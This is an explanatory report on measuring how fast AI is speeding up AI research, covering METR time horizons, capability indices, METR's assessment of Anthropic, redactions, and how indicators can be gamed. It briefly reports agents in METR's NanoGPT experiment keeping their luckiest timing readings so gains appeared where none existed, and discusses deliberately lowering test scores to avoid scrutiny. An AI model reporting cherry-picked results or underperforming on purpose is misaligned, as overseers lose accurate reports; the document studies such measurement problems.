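METR publishes its analysis code and raw results, so others can redo the statistics. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test whether difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. It mostly does, but difficulty is nearly flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

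In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how errors in the human task times affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, and ErnestScribbler had to ask METR for the data needed to check this.

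So the trend looks solid, but not the exact horizons. Neither analysis can show whether a private task was ambiguous, badly graded or far removed from real research, because that would require reading the task.

### The November 2026 update

METR's replacement came out on November 20. The full title of the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, includes the claim that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and open-ended tasks that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

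AI continued to improve rapidly on tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year.

Models did worse on judgment. In one task, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers scored. The researchers considered none of them useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were graded "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier, so an evaluation can apparently get close to the standard without being worth using. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

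The judgment tasks are closer to choosing a research direction, and they are harder to train on because they have no automatic grader. But there are few of them and the grades are coarse, so a year of progress appears as only a step or two on a short scale. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

The longer tasks have a different weakness. Most of their human times are estimates, because measuring them is expensive. At $150 an hour, one person's attempt at a 40-hour task costs $6,000, and a 400-hour task would cost $60,000. If horizons grow tenfold a year, a suite of tasks ten times as long as today's best models can manage will need replacing after about a year. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that many academics in 2024 were shocked by the $100,000 cost of GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

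Even an accurate horizon may be a poor guide to everyday work. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at an 80% success rate. The horizons measured inside the companies were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam estimates that the same models' horizons on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

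Naam extrapolated those estimates from a capability index, so METR didn't measure them. Part of the gap could also arise because METR times people who are new to a task, while an employee who knows the project would finish sooner. Some internal tasks may have been impossible. But these reasons probably don't explain the whole factor of 30 or 40, and the most likely reason for much of it is that real jobs are vaguer and messier than any task an evaluator can grade by machine.

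### A measure in dollars

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure with no maximum score, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an AI agent and people would improve something by the same amount. The agent gets more done than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The budget covers labor, tokens and computing power for experiments.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Using interviews with two prolific contributors and an AI model's estimates, it estimated that people need about 16 hours, or very roughly $2,500, to make training 1% faster. It then ran agents six times, starting from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. After more than $10,000 of spending, METR estimated expenditure horizons between zero and $3,000. At the human rate, spending $3,000 would make training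 1.2% faster, which saves about one second.

In the same experiment, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but when METR measured their final programs again, neither was faster than the starting point. Training times vary by chance, and the agents had kept the luckiest readings. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did make real improvements.

A continuous score gives more information per run than a pass or a fail, and a faster record is always possible. But the contest problem is public, and OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they train on it. Training on it would make a company's agents look better in the short run than they would be on new problems. METR also has trouble choosing which record to start from. If it picks an old one, the model may have already read about later improvements, while a recent one may already include the easy gains that other agents found. And if agents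 ever do more than people at every budget, the curves for agents and people won't cross, so there will be no expenditure horizon to report. METR would then measure how much an agent has to spend for each 1% gain.

### Tests inside Anthropic

Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability also became too easy, so the company relied on a staff survey for Claude Opus 4.6 instead. Anthropic could no longer cite a failed test as evidence that the model couldn't replace a researcher, though full marks didn't prove that it could.

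METR notes that the Mythos Preview system card reports research tests with pass marks based on how long people take to reach a given score. Such a test gives one warning, when a model first passes. Continuous scores could keep showing differences after that, if the task left room for improvement.

A developer's teams may also use its private suite to choose between models, and keeping the suite secret from the public doesn't prevent this. The company could give some of the tasks to a separate group that tells the training teams only whether a model has crossed a threshold, much as SparseValidate would. Outsiders would still have to take the company's word that the groups were separate.

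An independent evaluator can do somewhat better by keeping its current tasks private and publishing each one once the best models pass it reliably. Outsiders could then check whether the old tasks were fair, and the evaluator would lose little, because those tasks no longer distinguish the strongest models. But developers would learn more about the format, and the evaluator would have to pay for longer, more expensive replacements every year.

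## Is AI progress itself speeding up, and how much of that is due to AI?

If AI speeds up AI research, models should start to improve faster. The most direct way to check is to score every model on one scale, plot the scores against time and see whether the line gets steeper. This avoids having to guess how much a saved hour or an extra experiment adds to progress. But more computing power, more staff and new training methods can also make the line steeper, so it is harder to work out how much of any change AI caused.

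### How a capability index works

A single benchmark covers too narrow a range to show a long trend, because every early model scores near zero on a hard benchmark and every recent model gets nearly full marks on an easy one. A capability index links many benchmarks through the models that have been tested on several of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that combines nearly 40 benchmarks.

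For a similar index of mathematics tests, Epoch AI uses a formula that can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *p* is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. Nobody knows *C* or *D* beforehand. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the results together, so a question counts as hard if models that do well elsewhere get it wrong.

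Suppose *a* is 0.1 and a question has a difficulty of 140. A model with a capability of 130 has a 27% chance of answering it, and one with a capability of 150 has a 73% chance. On a question with a difficulty of 110, their chances are 88% and 98%, so the easier question separates the two models much less.

The ECI's units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and all other scores are scaled from those two. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't really the same improvement as going from 115 to 130. "Twice as fast" on the ECI means gaining twice as many points a year, which doesn't necessarily mean that practical ability grows twice as fast.

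Anthropic's version, the AECI, adds the company's internal test results and unreleased models. To put these on the same scale as the public data, Anthropic needs tests and models that appear in both datasets. There are few of them, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on how Anthropic used the index for Claude Mythos Preview.

### The acceleration of 2024

Progress had already sped up once before coding agents were in wide use. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looked for a change of slope among 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. The analysis went as follows:

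1. Keep only the 17 models that set a new record.
2. Fit two straight lines that meet at a break date, and repeat this for 5,000 possible dates.
3. Choose the date that gives the smallest squared errors.
4. Check whether two lines fit better than one, after a penalty for the extra flexibility.

The best-fitting date for the break was April 8, 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before then and 15.5 points a year afterward, or 1.85 times as fast. Two lines fitted clearly better than one, but with only 17 data points, the size and timing of the change are uncertain. The 90% interval for the ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the break could have come at any time from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch also didn't test a smooth curve, which would represent a gradual speedup.

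The likely causes are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and greater use of reinforcement learning. Claude Code didn't appear until 2025, even as a preview. So people nearly doubled the slope of the index by changing how they trained models, and a second change of about the same size can't by itself be evidence that AI contributed.

In April 2026, Epoch AI repeated the exercise with four measures and eight types of curve, which it judged by how well they predicted later results. Progress had accelerated on three of the measures, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models. There was no acceleration on the fourth, which was built from a coding test called WeirdML V2. The test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. The test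 may also have begun too late to reveal the change, since it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's report of November 5, 2026, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is the most thorough attempt so far to find out whether AI is speeding up a company's progress. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

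METR compared the growth of the AECI since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | New rate compared with the old one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising |

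At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress in one year. The 95% interval accounts for noise in the data but not for the possibility that the main analysis is wrong. The estimate of 1.1 times in the second row of the table is more worrying, because it would leave hardly any acceleration to explain.

METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its gains since then. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case those companies' scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

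METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but thinks other factors probably influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

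These figures imply a smaller effect of AI than the headline. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI's 80% share of the increase is 0.72. Without that contribution, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.18 times the old pace, so AI makes its progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1.9 / 1.18). The figure would be somewhat higher if AI was already helping before October 2025. For example, it would be about 1.7 if AI had already been adding 10% to the pace.

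### A jump or a steeper line?

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored far above its predecessors. A single large jump can make a fitted line steeper even if progress was no faster before or after it. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that the faster pace could be temporary. Mythos reportedly belonged to a new tier of larger models, and progress might slow again with later models.

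Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that this explanation could fit the public models alone, but argues that the unreleased models rule it out because they continue to climb steeply. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 times, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9 times.

AI progress could have both jumped once and then continued at a faster rate. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI model redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. If the slope changes ten weeks after the jump, to give researchers time to use the new model, the ratio is 1.69. dprkay guesses that Anthropic was progressing about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2 times.

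The case for more than a jump therefore depends on a few models that outsiders can't test, and on dating those models consistently with older ones. Suppose a company gains 15 points every year, and analysts date its old models by their release but its newest one by the end of training, two months before release. The last year's gain then seems to have taken ten months, so the slope rises to 18 points a year although the company's pace hasn't changed.

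### Compute, staff and training methods

METR, which had Anthropic's figures for training compute, is confident that faster growth in compute didn't cause the acceleration. Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. An index tends to rise by a constant amount each time training compute is multiplied by the same factor, so steady exponential growth in compute produces a straight line, and compute would have to grow faster to bend it upward. In Cotra's model, compute and algorithms each contribute half of normal progress, so compute alone would have to contribute three times as much as before to double the total. If compute used to triple every year, it would now have to grow 27-fold (3 × 3 × 3) every year, and METR would be very unlikely to miss such a large change in Anthropic's figures.

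However, labs also need computing power for experiments, and Tadepalli argues that this compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. In Greenblatt's model, where software progress depends on compute to the power 0.45, a lab with twice the experiment compute it would otherwise have had makes software progress 37% faster without any help from AI. Anthropic could afford more compute. In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* put its revenue growth at tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI.

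Hiring could have a similar effect, though again only if staff grew faster than before. According to dprkay, two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and one considered it the biggest factor. New employees and new AI tools both take time to become useful.

A change in training methods may be the hardest cause to rule out. *METR time horizons* attributes the rapid growth of recent years partly to labs using more of their compute for reinforcement learning. A lab can raise that share from almost nothing to half only once, so progress would speed up for a while and then slow down. The post predicted the slowdown for 2026 or 2027. If Anthropic's progress is still twice as fast at the end of 2027, this explanation will look much weaker.

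Anthropic credited human research for the jump at Mythos Preview. That is compatible with METR's view that AI matters more now than it did in late 2025, because a model's score reflects the work that went into building it, and Mythos could raise only the scores of later models.

Little public evidence supports AI's 80% share. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version. She finds that the labor uplift needed to double progress, about 10, "lines up surprisingly well" with the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic's staff informally reported. This agreement is only weak support because both figures are very uncertain, but METR's conclusion would be much harder to believe if staff had reported an uplift of 2.

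### What Anthropic redacted

According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions cover most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say that it had seen these things, but not what they showed.

The redactions make some of METR's conclusions harder to check than others. Readers can see and redraw the AECI graph, as dprkay did, although they can't check the scores of the unreleased models. They can check much less of the reasoning behind the 80%. One researcher's favored explanation for the acceleration appears in the report only as "[redacted non-AI factor]", so outside readers can't judge whether METR was right to give it less weight than AI.

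Publishing all the redacted evidence would let other people form their own view, but they might disagree as much as they do now. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

Some facts about the process also affect how far to trust METR's judgement. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

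On the other hand, METR doesn't seem to have been looking for a large effect. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR was also willing to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

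### Public scores for Anthropic and OpenAI

Epoch AI's published scores for released models allow a rough check that doesn't rely on the AECI. The table below shows the rise in each company's best score divided by the time it took. For Anthropic, the first period runs from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the second from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5. For OpenAI, the first runs from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5 Pro, and the second from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro.

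| Company | Points per year, early 2024 to autumn 2025 | From then until its latest record | From then until July 24, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.9 | 22.4 (1.7 times) | 19.1 (1.5 times) |
| OpenAI | 15.2 | 21.1 (1.4 times) | 14.4 (0.9 times) |

The last column includes the weeks in which a company released nothing better than its record. OpenAI's progress shows either a clear acceleration or none, depending on whether those three months are counted. The method is too crude to give a precise figure for either company, but Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up by this measure too, and by more than OpenAI's.

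Part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up. Its best model was about 3 points behind OpenAI's in autumn 2025 and almost 1 point ahead by June 2026. If Anthropic had stayed 3 points behind, its rate would have been about 17 points a year, or 1.3 times the old rate. Catching up is usually easier than leading, because a company that is behind can copy ideas that others have shown to work. AI may still have helped Anthropic catch up.

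According to Epoch, the public frontier as a whole has advanced at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. METR's time horizons don't clearly show a new acceleration either. *METR time horizons* reported tenfold growth a year in early 2026, and Faisal reported the same rate from Kinniment and colleagues' November update. If the pace of progress on those tasks had doubled between the two estimates, horizons would now be growing a hundredfold a year. But METR changed its tasks between the estimates, the November update covers only public models, and a trend fitted over a long period can hide a recent change.

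### Do OpenAI's and Google's results contradict METR?

Grendel1209 argued against METR that agents should have had a large effect at OpenAI too, where the number of experiments has almost levelled out. Public scores also support this argument, since OpenAI set no new record on Epoch's index between late April and late July.

The best reply is that the effect may not have had time to appear. OpenAI reports that its agents' total running time was below its researchers' working time until June 2026, and a model released in July was mostly the product of earlier work. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks that summer because of a security incident, which may have delayed releases regardless of the speed of research.

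But the delay is a problem for METR's conclusion too. Anthropic's line gets steeper from October 2025, so the cause must have started some months earlier. Coding agents were much weaker then, and if they take as long to affect the models as this reply assumes, they can't have caused much of the early acceleration. METR avoids the contradiction by crediting AI mainly with the current pace. That may well be right, but then only a few recent models can serve as evidence.

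The capability index in OpenAI's November report is the company's own version of the ECI. An internal index can include unreleased models, so it is less affected by gaps between releases. OpenAI had warned in September that progress probably wouldn't keep up with its counts of code and experiments, because the tasks hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

Google's public scores show how such gaps can mislead. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 154.6 in February, and the Flash models that followed over the next five months all scored slightly lower. Someone who used only this index would have concluded that Google had stopped making progress, when it simply hadn't released a larger model.

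Google's October finding of no significant acceleration and its AI chief's later remark that self-improvement was a major factor could both be true. Cotra points out that researchers use up the easy improvements first, so a lab needs ever more labor to keep the same pace. If AI supplies that labor, it can be a major reason why models are improving even when the pace is steady, because progress might have slowed without it.

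### The index still consists of benchmarks

A capability index is harder to inflate than any single benchmark, because a suspiciously high score on one of 40 tests has little effect on the index. But many of the tests consist of coding or mathematics problems with answers that a computer can grade, and reinforcement learning on such problems can raise many scores at once. METR therefore limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and considers the link to wider abilities uncertain.

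Tuning models to benchmarks raises their scores, but it steepens the trend only if companies do more of it over time. A constant five-point gain for every model since 2024 would leave the slope unchanged. *Over eight months of progress in two* raises the possibility that Anthropic optimizes for its internal benchmarks, which would put the AECI above Epoch's independent scores. The public scores make it unlikely that this explains the whole acceleration, but they don't rule out heavier training on the kinds of task that both indices contain.

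The strongest models are also the hardest to place on the index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that most benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, and that the result can depend on which ones an analyst includes. In the earlier example, a model with a capability of 170 has a 95% chance of answering each question of difficulty 140 correctly. With 200 such questions, the standard error in its score is 1.5 percentage points, or more than 3 points on the index. With 200 questions of difficulty 170, the error on the index would fall to 1.4 points. Errors in the newest models' scores matter a lot because those models have the most influence on the recent slope.

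People also design new benchmarks in response to the latest models, and developers then train models to do well on them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that this could have produced the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and METR's time horizons. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence than it seems. dprkay suspects the same process might make indices look straighter than real progress.

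### Measuring compute efficiency

AI progress can be measured by compute efficiency instead of the slope of an index. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a fixed score falls each year to about a sixth of what it was the year before. At that rate, a score that took 36 million chip-hours of training to reach would take 6 million a year later and 1 million the year after that.

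Tracking efficiency rules out the most obvious rival explanation, since a lab can't improve its training efficiency just by training a larger model. Efficiency is also more sensitive than overall progress to faster research. Suppose that each year training compute triples and efficiency improves sixfold, which together are worth 18 times as much compute. Doubling the pace of overall progress would require a yearly factor of 18 × 18, or 324. If compute still only triples, efficiency would have to improve 108-fold in a year, which is 2.6 times as fast as before on a logarithmic scale.

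Efficiency figures can mislead in other ways:

- Developers often keep training compute secret. *Over eight months of progress in two* has to guess that Mythos used around 10^27 operations, from what is known about Anthropic's total supply.
- A small model can learn from the output of a larger one. If analysts count only the small model's own training, it looks very efficient. dprkay thinks that learning from Mythos may partly explain why Anthropic's Opus models have improved so quickly.
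- Reasoning models do more computing when they answer, so they can reach the same score with less training. Some of the apparent gain is then a shift of cost from the developer to the user.
- More compute for experiments helps researchers find better methods, so faster gains in efficiency could still come from chips instead of AI.

METR saw Anthropic's own estimates of algorithmic progress, but Anthropic redacted them. A company that doesn't want to publish such estimates could instead train a small model each quarter with its latest methods, without help from larger models, and report how much compute it took to reach a fixed score on tests that its researchers don't use for tuning. Competitors would learn how quickly the company's methods were improving but not what the methods were. This test could mislead, because some methods that work well in small models fail in large ones.

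## Which measures warn early, and which resist gaming?

Measures that give early warning of faster research tend to be easier to train on than those that register it late. In the table, "early" and "late" are relative to when research itself speeds up.

| Measure | What it reads | Early or late | Cost | How people can distort it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | What people expect | Earliest | Low | Keep the question vague | Anyone, once the outcome is known |
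| Public benchmarks | Ability on published tasks | Months early | Low | Train on the tasks | Anyone |
| Private test suites | Ability on hidden tasks | Months early, until models pass most tasks | High to build, lower to run | Train on similar tasks, report the best of many tries | The owner or an auditor |
| Computing power for internal AI use | How much a company relies on its own AI | Possibly a little early | Low for the company | Run wasteful agents | An auditor |
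| Records of AI use | What staff hand over to AI | About the same time | Low | Use tokens needlessly | An auditor with the logs |
| Counts of code and experiments | Products of the work | About the same time | Low | Pad code, shrink experiments | An auditor |
| Staff surveys | What staff believe | Weeks late | Low | Choose the wording or the respondents | Anyone who times the same staff |
| Randomized trials | Time saved on real tasks | Four to six months late | High | Hold back tasks, publish selectively | Anyone, if the data are public |
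| Hiring | Demand for researchers | Usually late | Low | Change job titles | Outsiders, in part |
| Compute efficiency | Quality of training methods | Months late | Moderate | Leave out some of the computing power | An auditor |
| Pace of model improvement | Results of research | Up to a year late | Low once the tests exist | Tune models to the tests | Anyone, for public models |

An auditor is often the only outsider who could check a figure. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey. None of this evidence was public, and METR had seen some of it only through other work with the company.

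### Why the two virtues conflict

A test can give early warning because it needs only a model and some tasks. Evaluators can run it before any employee has used the model, and easily repeat it for the next one. But because the test is easy to repeat, a developer can also use it to train the model. A trial or a count of experiments is harder to train on because it depends on people doing real work, but its results come only after that work is done.

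The two broadest lists of indicators follow this pattern. Toner and colleagues class benchmarks and measures of general ability as possible leading indicators, and most signs from inside companies as possible trailing ones. Chan and colleagues also treat benchmarks as leading, but warn that many of their other metrics record automation that has already happened, which may leave much less time to respond. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, call even benchmark scores lagging. Both descriptions can be right, since a score comes after the company has trained a model but before staff use it.

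Tests may also give the least warning when people most need it. Toner and colleagues expect little evidence about AI's ability to set research strategy until shortly before AI can do all of the research. They suggest watching how quickly models move from engineering to experiments to ideas. If the first move took two years and the second took one, the next might take only a few months.

How much warning a measure gives also depends on which level of AI involvement people watch. Bodkin and colleagues report that in August 2026, AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of Anthropic's research and development, a share that can hardly rise further. Claude led 26%, and that share still had plenty of room to change.

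### What a six-month delay does

Suppose true uplift grows by a constant percentage each month, from 1.3 to 2 in a year. The yearly growth factor *g* is 2 / 1.3, or 1.54. A measure published *d* years late then reads

published figure = true uplift / *g*^*d*

With a delay of six months, *g*^*d* is 1.24, so the published figure is 1.6 when the truth is 2.

Suppose a rule takes another six months to come into force. If the company waits to act until the published figure reaches 2, it acts in month 18, when true uplift is 2.5, and the rule comes into force in month 24, when true uplift is 3.1. To have the rule in force when true uplift reaches 2, the company would have to act on a published figure of 1.3. METR's first trial could reliably detect an uplift of about 1.25 or more, so a trial of that size would only just be precise enough.

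Readers could correct for the delay by multiplying the published figure by 1.24. But the right multiplier depends on how fast uplift is growing, which is usually what they disagree about. If growth has recently sped up, the correction will be too small.

A company's choice of what to publish can add to the delay. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version and suggested in November that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Readers of the public report alone couldn't tell whether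 the figure was 1.97 or 1.4.

### What the indicators showed in 2025 and 2026

The dates below are when each result came out, which was sometimes long after the work it describes.

| Published | Indicator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | METR's first trial | AI slowed experienced developers down |
| November 2025 | Anthropic staff survey on Claude Opus 4.5 | Median uplift of 2 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic survey of 132 staff, held in August | 1.5 times as productive |
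| Early 2026 | METR's time horizons | Tenfold growth a year, against threefold before 2024 |
| February 2026 | METR's second trial | Probably a larger speed-up than before, on very weak evidence |
| April 2026 | Anthropic staff survey on Claude Mythos Preview | Uplift of about 4 |
| Spring 2026 | Anthropic's capability index | About six months of progress in two |
| July 2026 | Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's merged code | Researcher uplift above 2 |
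| August 2026 | Anthropic's risk report | Significantly faster, but less than twice |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's records of AI use | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday |
| September 2026 | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Speed-up of at least 1.5 times |
| October 2026 | Google's safety report | No significant acceleration at Google |
| November 2026 | METR's assessment of Anthropic | About twice the old pace |
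| November 2026 | METR's longer tasks | Time horizons still growing tenfold a year |

The November staff survey looks like the first warning of Anthropic's faster pace, which METR dates from October 2025. It deserves only some credit for this, because the developers in METR's first trial also believed that AI was speeding them up, and they were wrong. If people nearly always report a speed-up, their reports will come first whenever a real one arrives. The two Anthropic surveys from late 2025 were also published in reverse order, so uplift would have seemed to fall from 2 to 1.5, although the lower figure came from an earlier survey about older models.

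Time horizons more plausibly gave early warning. They measured what models could do instead of what people believed, and their growth had sped up before coding agents were in wide use. A reader in early 2026 could have inferred that agents would soon handle much longer research tasks. But the trend didn't show how much this would speed up research, and changes in training methods probably explained much of the trend. The slowdown that *METR time horizons* predicted had not appeared by METR's November update.

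METR's first trial was probably the most misleading indicator, because people kept applying it after the tools had changed. In wunan's LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's reported uplift of 2, one participant disbelieved the figure because METR had found that people overestimate AI's help. That finding was a good reason to lower the figure but a poor guide to how much, because the trial had mostly tested models from early 2025.

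The slope of the capability index took about a year to become clear. In the spring, Todd looked at evidence including benchmarks, revenue, staff surveys and the price of computing power, and concluded it was too early to tell. Mowshowitz dates the first estimate of at least 1.5 times to about six weeks before METR's assessment, nearly a year after the faster pace began.

METR (2026) raised this possibility earlier, in May, when it objected that Anthropic's argument about risk had overlooked a large acceleration before full automation. But METR was warning about a gap in the reasoning and had not yet measured such an acceleration.

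### Forecasts against outcomes

According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That looks much too low next to METR's later estimate of 1.9 times for Anthropic.

The forecast may have been nearly right if it referred to AI's own contribution. If AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR guesses, it made Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast. Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below 50% after accounting for growth in computing power for research. At 50%, AI would account for 0.45 of the rise from 1 to 1.9. Progress without it would be 1.45, so AI would make progress 1.31 times as fast. Any share between about 28% and 49% would put AI's effect inside Greenblatt's range.

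Tadepalli also points out that AI gives a company a reason to buy more computing power for research, since more productive researchers have more ideas to test. Some of the growth in computing power could therefore be an indirect effect of AI. A forecast can settle this only if it specifies beforehand which effects count, the company, the index, and the baseline.

Todd's calculation in the spring depended on a similar judgement. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4, but Greenblatt estimated that labor productivity had risen by a factor of only 1.6, which would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.2. METR's later result weakens the case for such a large discount. It doesn't show that the staff were right in April, because models improved a lot between April and October, and METR measured the pace of progress rather than the uplift of individual people.

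Longer forecasts changed quickly too. METR's *Notes* include a model Kwa published in February 2026, which predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. In November, by Mowshowitz's account, Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures and concluded near-full automation was plausible by the end of 2027. Nobody can score either forecast yet, and Todd's assumes that a trend measured over less than a year will continue.

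Forecasts are an exception to the trade-off because developers can't train a model on the answer to a question about next year. But people can judge a forecaster only after the outcomes are known, and it takes many questions to distinguish skill from luck. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* is a pilot study of this kind of forecasting. An auditor could also ask a company to deposit its internal forecasts, then score them a year later. Such forecasts already exist, since METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model during its assessment.

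### Computing power and hiring as signals

Private test suites can also give early warning and be fairly hard to train on, but only for a short time. METR's original time-horizon suite gave useful measurements for a little over a year before models became too good for it to measure.

The way a company divides its computing power might stay useful as a measure for longer. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing the computing power a company uses to run AI for its own staff with the amount it uses to serve customers. If the company doubles its chips and divides them as before, this ratio stays the same. If the ratio rises from 1:4 to 1:2, the company has shifted computing power toward its own staff's use of AI, perhaps before the resulting research has improved any model.

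Inflating this ratio is expensive when chips are scarce, because a chip running a pointless agent can't serve a paying customer. But the ratio could still rise without any change in research if customers left, or if staff wasted tokens as they did at Amazon. Toner and colleagues propose a more specific measure, the ratio of computing power used for experiments designed mainly by AI to that used for experiments designed mainly by people. It would show how far managers trust AI's judgement, but a company would have to record who designed each experiment.

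Computing power's share of research spending is easier to calculate and harder to interpret. If a company spends $60 million on computing power and $40 million on everything else, the share is 60%. A 30% rise in the price of chips would raise the share to 66% with no change in how anyone works. Such a rise is realistic, since Todd reports that the price of renting computing power rose 30% in four months in early 2026, after years of falling by about 30% annually. Todd treats the price itself as a signal, because it should rise as AI can do more valuable work per chip. Outsiders can track the price and no single AI company can easily fake it, but it reflects demand from the whole economy.

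Hiring could give some warning if managers plan ahead. Toner and colleagues give the example of a company that lays off junior research engineers and hires research scientists, perhaps because it expects AI to take over the engineering soon. But they think that if automation moves quickly, AI could sideline people before hiring changes. Chan and colleagues say human labor may become more valuable just before full automation, since each person can direct more AI work. Headcount might then keep rising until AI removes the last human bottleneck. Continued hiring is therefore very weak evidence against automation, though a fall in headcount would be some evidence for it.

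Outsiders can estimate headcount from sites such as LinkedIn, but they can learn much less about computing power, which Chan and colleagues consider highly sensitive. In 2024, many leading companies stopped publishing even how much they used to train their models.

### Using one measure to check another

Evaluators can use a cheap early test to decide when to pay for a slower, more reliable study. Suppose research speeds up sharply in 10 of 100 quarters, and the test flags 9 of those 10 but also 18 of the other 90. An evaluator who runs the slower study only after a flag will run 27 studies instead of 100, and the speed-up will be real in 9 of them.

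Under this arrangement, lowering the test score is a more serious form of gaming than raising it. A company that inflates its score by training on the test makes the evaluator pay for an unnecessary study, but one that lowers its score, for example by giving the model poor tools, prevents the study from happening. To guard against this, the evaluator could also run the study in a random tenth of the 73 quarters without a flag, which would add about seven studies. It should recruit participants in advance, because a trial that takes six months to report would use up most of the time gained by testing early.

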